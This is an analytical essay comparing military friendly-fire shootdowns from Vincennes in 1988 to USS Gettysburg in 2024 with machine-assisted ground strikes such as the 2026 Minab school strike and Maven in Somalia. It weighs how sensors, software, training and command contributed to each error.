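When a force shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft, the aircraft's true identity soon becomes clear. Investigators can therefore compare that identity with radar recordings, logbooks and testimony, while units in the field usually don't know what a track really is. However, many investigators work for the service that fired. Knowing from the start that the aircraft was misidentified also makes warning signs look clearer to them than they did in the control room.

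### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by Iranian fighters. Its route to Dubai took it towards the ship. About seven minutes into the flight, Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner accurately. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviews what the crew knew. The aircraft answered IFF in Mode 3, which airliners use, and was inside a commercial air corridor 20 miles wide. But it was 27 minutes behind schedule and three or four miles off the corridor's centre line, and its pilots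 did not answer repeated radio warnings. The crew labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile".

An operator then picked up an IFF reply in Mode 2, a military mode, and announced that the contact was an F-14. According to the ship's intelligence, Iranian F-14s used that code. But the Airbus was not transmitting in Mode 2. The operator had set the IFF equipment to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and this setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the reply may have come from another aircraft near the airfield. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label.

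Crowe argued that this mistake made little difference, because without it the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain, Will Rogers, would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the default label mattered more than the mistake, because it meant the crew needed proof that the aircraft was harmless, and Rogers had less than five minutes to get it.

The crew also came to believe that the airliner was descending towards them, as an attacker might, although it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet. Rogers had received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. An operator then reported that it was losing height, and three others in the control room agreed, though they may have got the idea from one another. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

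Investigators could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the recorded data. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, discusses two possible explanations. Operators may have read the falling distance to the aircraft as a falling altitude, or they may have been looking at the wrong aircraft because the airliner's track number had changed, as Captain Kristen Dotterway later reconstructed. Vincennes had given the airliner the number 4474, while another ship, USS Sides, had entered it as 4131. The computers may have detected the duplicate and kept only 4131. Soon afterwards, 4474 belonged to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received figures for that descending aircraft.

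This reconstruction is plausible but unproven. If it is right, the network correctly merged two tracks of the same aircraft but still misled the crew, because nothing alerted them that the track number had changed.

The display made either mistake harder to notice because it did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitudes from different times in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, recalls arguing with his boss for such an indicator in the mid-1970s. He gave this account long after the event, but Crowe's review also recommended that the Navy consider adding one.

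The crew had reason to expect an attack. Iranian F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an operation around the 4 July holiday. The official investigation pointed to "scenario fulfilment", in which people reinterpret evidence to fit what they expect. According to Ding, later studies placed more emphasis on the volume of information and the awkward displays. These explanations are compatible, since an operator who has to work out a trend under pressure may be more likely to reach the answer they expect.

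Crowe concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the crew rejected a correct identification by the combat system. Aegis gave correct altitudes, but the F-14 label came from people. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed, while the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy had still decided to modify the displays. The Navy disciplined nobody. Crowe, the most senior officer of the forces that fired, held Iran mainly responsible because it had started the gunfight and let an airliner fly into it.

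### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot units were deployed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, they had no assigned role against aircraft. They shot down two friendly aircraft because the software had labelled each one as a missile.

On the night of 22 March, two British Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, and the leading aircraft landed safely. A Patriot battery mistook the other for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. FlightGlobal reported that investigators suspected a power failure in the aircraft's IFF equipment, which had seemed to the crew to be working normally. Without an IFF response, the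 aircraft met the broad missile criteria in Patriot's software.

FlightGlobal reported that the battery was also working alone, because vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf. Its newly trained operators had about a minute to decide. Other units might have told them that friendly aircraft were returning to the base, but the battery could not receive the wider air picture.

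Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the Patriot battery misidentifying the Tornado while following its self-defence rules of engagement. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists eight contributory factors named by the inquiry. Only one concerns the Tornado itself, the condition of its IFF. Five concern Patriot: its missile criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and crew training, its IFF procedures, and the battery's isolation. The other two are aircraft routing and airspace control, and orders and instructions.

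The British board also considered whether the crew could have waited. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an analysis by the Indian Air Force officer Shukla, reports that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the area, and that a pause could have given the system or the crew time to correct the label. If the contact had been such a missile, waiting might have killed the crew. Waiting was the better choice only because the threat was so unlikely, and the crew's training and rules did not reflect how unlikely it was.

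In early April another Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The software had labelled his F/A-18 a ballistic missile. Ding links this label to the "ghost tracks" that can arise when neighbouring Patriot radars follow the same aircraft. This time the operators were in contact with other units, whose matching reports made them more confident in the wrong label. Better communications might have saved the Tornado, but the operators who fired on the F/A-18 needed evidence from a source that did not share the error.

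In a third incident, which happened between these two, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it, causing no casualties.

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft could not reliably exchange and match their tracks. A Patriot battery's closest link was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. The board recommended better IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control. It cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

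The crews trusted the software largely because of their training. According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but this information did not reach operator training. Units learned to react quickly and trust the system "without question", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. In laboratory experiments, people also accept wrong advice from machines, but the Army had in effect instructed these crews to do so.

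### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier.

According to the final report that Iran's civil aviation authority published in March 2021, the unit had moved its mobile missile system and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran therefore appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre. The operator then fired two missiles without the required permission.

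The misalignment was an extreme case of the registration errors that affect radar networks. An error of 107 degrees shifts an aircraft's displayed position by 1.6 times its distance from the radar. Because the link to the command centre was not working, staff there could not compare the target with the flights leaving Tehran, and the operator had no independent check on a display that was consistent but false.

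This account comes from Iran, whose forces fired. A Canadian government team, which investigated separately because many of the victims had ties to Canada, found no evidence of a deliberate attack. It blamed the Iranian authorities for leaving the airspace open to airliners while their air defences were on high alert.

### USS Gettysburg

The case with the most modern equipment occurred in the Red Sea on the night of 21 December 2024. USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, was in charge of air and missile defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group. It shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18F Super Hornets and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. The ship and the jets had Mode 5 IFF and Link 16, and the group used the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) to share radar data.

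The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* report its main findings. The TWZ article also draws on a briefing by Navy officers.

Gettysburg had operated with the carrier strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had entered the Red Sea just three days before it. A strike group official told investigators that a joint exercise before the deployment had been too short to try another method when one did not work. Nobody from Gettysburg helped plan the group's first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen, which was launched on 21 December. According to Shukla, the crew had only a few printed slides from the briefing. These did not include the plan for the defending fighters or the zones in which ships and fighters would share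 responsibility for engagements.

Gettysburg's identification equipment had been failing for weeks. Shukla cites the watch officer's log, which recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown. Sometimes old IFF replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, or the system failed to match replies with CEC tracks. In the five hours before the shootdown, the equipment failed five times, and the crew reset it each time without telling the strike group. The group's commander had ordered every ship to have fully working IFF and did not know that Gettysburg's was faulty.

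Link 16 also failed that evening, from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 UTC. It had been working again for more than two hours when the ship fired, so the outage alone does not explain why the jets lacked a friendly label. Investigators also listed a fault affecting the Link 16 messages in which aircraft broadcast their own position and identity. That fault would have deprived the crew of another sign, separate from IFF, that the jets were friendly.

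The Houthis responded to the attack sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The carrier reassigned some of its strike aircraft to defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. By 21:51 all the strike aircraft had landed, but two Super Hornets that had been refuelling others were still in the air, along with some defending fighters and an E-2D radar aircraft. People on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier, so they could mistake a contact approaching the group for a missile before examining it.

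The crew could also see less because the ship had limited its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the E-2D was having radar trouble. The ship restored its radar coverage only shortly before firing. The watch in the control room also changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). The two jets appeared on their screens as unknown.

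A missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the interrogator is faulty, but only operators who know about the fault can allow for it. The new watch did not know about it, and investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

Shukla writes that at 23:23 UTC the crew detected two incoming tracks. Within about a minute they fired at the first, which they had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile, in what they believed was self-defence. It was a Super Hornet flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots. Its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, who were guiding it in to land when the other ship fired.

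The second jet was five nautical miles behind. WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025) gives the interval between the shots as 92 seconds, while Shukla's timeline gives about 40. The pilot saw the missile turn towards the aircraft and accelerated. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg's crew then prepared to engage a third Super Hornet, until someone in the control room shouted "abort". Nobody had warned the ship's helicopter crew, who were approaching the deck when the first missile launched, according to Shukla.

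The strike group worked by *command by negation*, in which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior countermands the action. Like software that attacks unless a person vetoes it, this arrangement has the weakness that silence allows an attack to continue. At about the time of the first shot, the group's legal officer noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, where there was supposed to be a cruise missile. A voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the battle for the strike group, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

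Most of that delay could not have affected the second launch, because an order to prevent it had to reach Gettysburg within 92 seconds of the first shot, or within 40 seconds if Shukla's timeline is right. Investigators still concluded that the admiral in command should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and some of Gettysburg's watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours.

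The investigation held Hodges responsible and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that action at several levels could have prevented the incident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of practice.

The Navy's public summary gives less attention to the equipment and leaves the impression that the shootdown was almost entirely a human failure. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, too little backup from others on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. Yet a Navy officer told reporters on the day of the release that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the service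 had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account of the software in early 2025, before the investigation came out. His article for Station HYPO, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, relies on sources he did not name. According to Eyer, three kinds of message tended to get stuck in the ship's command software: Mode 5 replies, aircraft's Link 16 reports of their own position, and reports from electronic warfare operators. He writes that the Navy had delivered the software without telling the crew about these faults. He also writes that one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced, and that another recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking.

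The Navy's later statements support Eyer's general claim about faulty IFF software, but not the details of what each operator saw. Eyer also says that Aegis sends a final Mode 5 query before every launch and will not fire at an aircraft that answers. If he is right, this safeguard relied on the same chain of equipment that had been failing all week, so it could have failed for the same reason as the original identification.

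### The losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz

On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. No one was killed. U.S. Central Command at first attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but that anonymous sources had told the Wall Street Journal a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Both governments called the shootdown friendly fire, but neither had explained how it happened, pending an investigation.

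How much the shootdown of the three F-15Es can show about automated identification depends on who fired. A Patriot crew would have depended heavily on the system's radar, IFF and classification software. A fighter pilot might have used the aircraft's own sensors, directions from a controller or eyesight. New Lines Magazine asks whether the F-15Es failed to answer IFF or whether the equipment or people on the other side missed the answer. Until an inquiry settles these questions, the shootdown is evidence that friendly fire remains a danger in a modern air defence, but not that software caused this incident.

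Even senior officials' first accounts can be badly wrong. After the Iran Air shootdown, Crowe said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Investigators found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

No inquiry has established why an F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to count the loss as a case of mistaken identity.

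### Causes compared

The table lists contributing factors in the five cases that inquiries have examined. "Possibly" marks an explanation that remains unconfirmed.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Flight 752, 2020 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Accurate radar; IFF reply possibly from another aircraft | No IFF reply from the Tornado | False missile track, possibly from nearby radars | Radar misaligned by 107 degrees | IFF faults; reduced radar coverage |
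| Link | Track number possibly changed without an alert | Battery isolated | Several units agreed on the wrong label | Report did not reach command | Link 16 outages; faulty reports of friendly positions |
| Label | F-14 fighter | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Hostile target | Unknown, then anti-ship missile |
| Display | No indicator of climb or descent | Poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft | Poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft | False direction of flight | Stale or missing IFF replies |
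| Training | Little experience of Aegis in combat | Taught to trust the software | Taught to trust the software | Realignment procedure not followed | Little practice with the strike group |
| Command | Simultaneous gunfight; key reports unchecked | Self-defence rules too permissive | Largely automatic operation | No permission to fire; airspace left open | No cease-fire order for almost five minutes |

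Investigators found problems at nearly every step in all five cases, so it is hard to say which problem was decisive. Repairing the Tornado's IFF would probably have saved the aircraft, but narrower criteria for identifying missiles or a working radio might have saved it too. An inquiry can show that one factor contributed to an accident without showing that the accident would have happened if the other factors had been absent.

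### Automation, people and poor data

The Patriot shootdowns are the strongest evidence for blaming automation. The software mislabeled aircraft as missiles, the Army had trained its crews to trust those labels, and the operators had little time or information to challenge them. People also contributed by choosing the criteria the software used to identify missiles, sending a battery to war without its communications equipment, and failing to pass on the test results.

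The Vincennes case supports the opposite view, because the computer had the right altitude and the crew believed something else. But the correct figure was of limited use to people who had to work out during a gunfight whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. If the track number did change automatically, software also contributed to the misunderstanding. The Gettysburg evidence is also mixed. Faulty software and equipment hid signs that the jets were friendly, and people then identified the jets as missiles despite other signs that they were not.

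According to the Iranian account of Flight 752, human error left the radar misaligned, and an operator decided to fire based on the false data it produced. Nothing in the account suggests that recognition software identified the aircraft as a threat. Slower, more manual equipment would not have prevented the mistake, but an automatic check of the radar's alignment might have.

Ding argues that the debate concentrates too much on the last few minutes before an accident, and that many of the errors go back to how the military buys software. Contractors build the system from a list of requirements, and operators test it only once the basic design has become too expensive to change. Ding notes that the official Vincennes report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and RCA not once. Boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators, who may be reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials.

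The evidence for this argument is good on Patriot, since testers had found the classification problem before the war. A US government audit of Aegis, based on interviews conducted before the Iran Air shootdown, also criticised the system's trials as unrealistic because crews could work out roughly when and from where the test threats would come. But Ding chose three accidents and one success to illustrate the theory, and these cases cannot show how often the same way of buying software produces systems that work safely. The theory also explains less about Flight 752, where the reported failures were mainly in procedure and communication.

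The cases are more alike in the evidence available than in their level of automation. In each, the people who fired believed they were under attack or might soon be, and they had no evidence they trusted that the aircraft was friendly or civilian. They had between one and a few minutes to find such evidence. An "unknown" label offered the aircraft little protection, because self-defence rules and wartime expectations allowed people to treat an unidentified aircraft as a threat.

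Human approval did not prevent the shootdowns. Rogers, Hodges and the Iranian operator all decided to fire, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The people who came closest to correcting an error had a different source of information, such as the legal officer who saw the blue tracks. An extra person looking at the same faulty display would have been less likely to notice the error.

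### Correct identifications and near misses

Inquiries examine failures, so they reveal little about how often the same systems work. The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003 as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft should be considered alongside that record, but it does not excuse them or show how many aircraft the software labelled correctly.

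An analyst who studied only the night Gettysburg shot down a friendly aircraft could likewise overestimate how often IFF faults lead to a shootdown. The faults were dangerous, but they usually did not have that result. Eleven faults a day amount to about 77 in the week before the shootdown, and none of the published accounts reports an earlier shot at a friendly aircraft. More than 30 Navy surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting in the region. On the night of the shootdown, the strike group fought off drones and missiles and landed all its strike aircraft.

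Inquiries also miss most false labels that somebody corrects in time. The public knows about the third Super Hornet because Gettysburg had already fired at two others. According to Ding, Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often in 2003 that pilots feared flying near them, yet few of those encounters led to a published investigation. Estimating how reliably crews and software identify aircraft would require counts of both these near misses and correct identifications, and no public record contains either.

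## Wartime records: machine-assisted identification of ground targets

After a strike on a building or car, people may dispute for years who was there, whereas a ship's crew that shoots down a friendly jet soon learns what it hit. The force that carried out the strike also holds most of the records. The public learns about machine-assisted strikes from official statements, a few published documents, anonymous officials, and outside organisations that count casualties. Named officials have to answer for their statements, but these are usually short and rarely admit fault. Anonymous officials give much more detail, though readers cannot tell whom they want to blame. Outside counts can cover hundreds of strikes, but the people who compile them seldom know how the military chose a target.

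### The first day of the war with Iran

The US and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. It hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, reports in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that the first days of bombing hit far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign.

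The best account of the Maven Smart System's (MSS) role comes from anonymous officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry. They told Bloomberg that staff in past wars had needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, MSS cut much of that work to several minutes. The system was used after intelligence had first described a target and before the later reviews.

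Nobody has published how many of the 1,000 targets came from recognition software, how many came from existing databases, or how many proposed targets staff rejected. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven could already support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, the pace that Army leaders hope for. The first day's strikes averaged about 40 an hour, but that count excludes targets that staff considered and rejected.

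The planners chose this pace to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. The officials said the same order left less time to finalise targets. One of the first day's targets provides the clearest evidence of what could go wrong.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The strike can be reconstructed fairly fully from Bloomberg's two main reports, the second of which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*.

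| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Builders complete walls and entrances that separate the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | Commercial satellite image |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no link to the targeting database | Anonymous sources |
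| After 2019 | Staff review the building several more times, and nobody updates the database | Anonymous sources |
| Early 2026 | The site enters MSS with its old military label and becomes a recommended first-day target | Anonymous officials in the inquiry |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school | Bloomberg, the United Nations and other investigators |

The targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering updates by hand. It is also the national source for no-strike lists. GAO wrote in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs, but its replacement is years behind schedule. At least two of the tools analysts use to annotate images have historically had no connection to MIDB, so a correct observation could remain in one system while commanders used another. Similarly, an aircraft's IFF reply can reach one ship and never appear on the next ship's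 display.

The New York Times reported that targeting staff were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that this imagery did not show the school. These details are hard to reconcile, because an image seven years old in 2026 would date from about 2019, after commercial satellites had photographed the playground. Either the military's image was older than that, or the people who used it did not recognise the site as a school.

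Lack of time only partly explains why the old label stayed in the database, because the reviews after 2019 took place in peacetime and didn't remove it either. But the rush before the war removed some of the last chances to correct it. American doctrine provides for an optional step called target vetting, in which officials look at new images and at any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, though the inquiry has raised questions about whether commanders followed the procedure properly. If the people vetting the school relied on the same database and the same old image, their agreement with the label added no evidence.

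After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up units to reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them. Cuts across several teams came to roughly 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left them out of planning. Such reviews, which included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, had become routine but were never mandatory. Officials do not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the Minab site.

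### What the software contributed

Some staff at Central Command relied too much on the artificial intelligence in MSS, according to the officials in the inquiry. These staff expected the platform to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

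People had labeled the site a naval base years before, and nothing in these accounts suggests that recognition software examined the school and identified it as one. MSS received that label, helped turn the site into a recommended target, and shortened the time staff spent on the list. Minab is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of image recognition and better evidence of automation bias, in the form of an error of omission.

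Even that reading depends on anonymous officials who already knew the outcome. Some may have wanted to blame a contractor, or the cuts, for a failure of military intelligence. Palantir has an interest in blaming the data. The two accounts can both be true, since Palantir could have supplied what its contract required while its customers believed they had bought more.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looks for facts that would disqualify the target, and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. An anonymous person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. That suggests software can do part of the checking that staff had expected, but the person gave no figures for how much it catches or how often it raises false alarms.

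### Findings and denials

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts set up by the Human Rights Council, published the most detailed public finding of responsibility on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and it found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence".

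The mission also concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building itself, so the missiles had not strayed from the compound next door. It accused the forces of recklessness, meaning that they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead, but it did not find that they knew the building was a school. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

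The mission's account of the intelligence differs from Bloomberg's in one respect. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials cited by Bloomberg described a fixed naval facility on a list of targets. Planners could have had both reasons, but they call for different checks, because an old satellite image might help to confirm a base but cannot show where a commander is that morning.

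The US government rejects the UN finding. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes a White House spokesperson who accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. President Trump said in June that nobody had purposefully attacked a girls' school, and in July that it might never be possible to establish what happened. But according to officials cited by Bloomberg, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and Reuters reported that an early internal review had found American responsibility likely.

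Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the full investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. One of Bloomberg's sources said the general's team submitted its report in April. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a further stage, which The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes as an intelligence review. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays the same CNN story and puts the delay at several months. In September officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months.

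The Pentagon had not published its findings at last report. In November, Iran's Mehr News Agency still reported in *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* that the Pentagon said it was investigating. That month Iran announced lawsuits in the United States and four European countries over the strike, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

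The death toll also remains uncertain. Iranian authorities initially gave a total of 168. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records that the Iranian judiciary's news agency counted at least 110 schoolchildren, 66 boys and 54 girls, although those two figures add up to 120. Four days later the authorities published pictures of 119 dead children, and by November Iranian state media reported 123. L'Orient Today's *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* cites Tehran's total of more than 175 children and teachers killed, while Bloomberg's June report put the toll at nearly 200.

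The lower totals are closer to one another. The UN mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes. It counted 22 of them at a sports centre in Lamerd, in a strike that Central Command denies carrying out, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who tried to impeach Hegseth, also gave a minimum of 156, according to Mehr, and included a teacher's unborn child in the count. The two figures may share a source. All the counts put the number of children killed at 110 or more, so the uncertainty does not change the scale of the error.

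### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether targeting software makes mistakes more or less common. In *Maven's dawn* (November 2026), Shabibi tried to address that question by comparing many strikes in Somalia, where Project Maven introduced its recognition software in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. The analysis uses Airwars' own records of strikes that local people, media or others attributed to American forces.

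Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

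The number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also changed, but "1 in 7" of 64 strikes is only about nine, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

Maven might still have caused the rise in strikes, since it was meant partly to find more targets faster. But other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes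 could have increased strikes and civilian deaths without new software. The looser rules began about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes made under both sets of rules.

The "after" period does not reliably represent Maven's use either, because troops there at first disconnected the software and nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes it influenced. Shabibi acknowledges that this secrecy makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. The headline of the partner version, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate about the timing but could easily lead readers to assume that AI caused the rise.

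The official civilian casualty count is also too low for a meaningful comparison of periods. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of air strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child in April 2018. Its internal documents recorded allegations that at least 18 civilians were killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. An allegation does not confirm a casualty, and outside monitors can be wrong about who carried out a strike or whether a victim was a fighter.

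According to Manson's book, the first generation of Maven's software correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. His remark describes loose conditions for an experiment, but it does not establish how any particular strike went wrong.

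### Which strikes used AI

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to identify targets for the strikes. The US military had not previously said this publicly about particular strikes.

One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the use of AI, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of it at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had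 described.

Both statements could be literally true, because investigators who never looked for AI would find no indication of it. Airwars, which has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, says that none examined the technology used to select the target. If the records do not contain that information, later researchers cannot recover it.

Al-Rawi's death also shows the limits of the term *false hostile*. If the car was a valid target, the software may have identified it correctly, and the error was failing to notice a bystander or accepting the risk to him. The same distinction applies to a strike on the Iranian port of Kuhestak on 1 September 2026. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* reports that the strike killed five civilians, most of them at a wedding. The United States said it had meant to hit a nearby communications tower, but recognizing the tower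 correctly would not have protected the guests.

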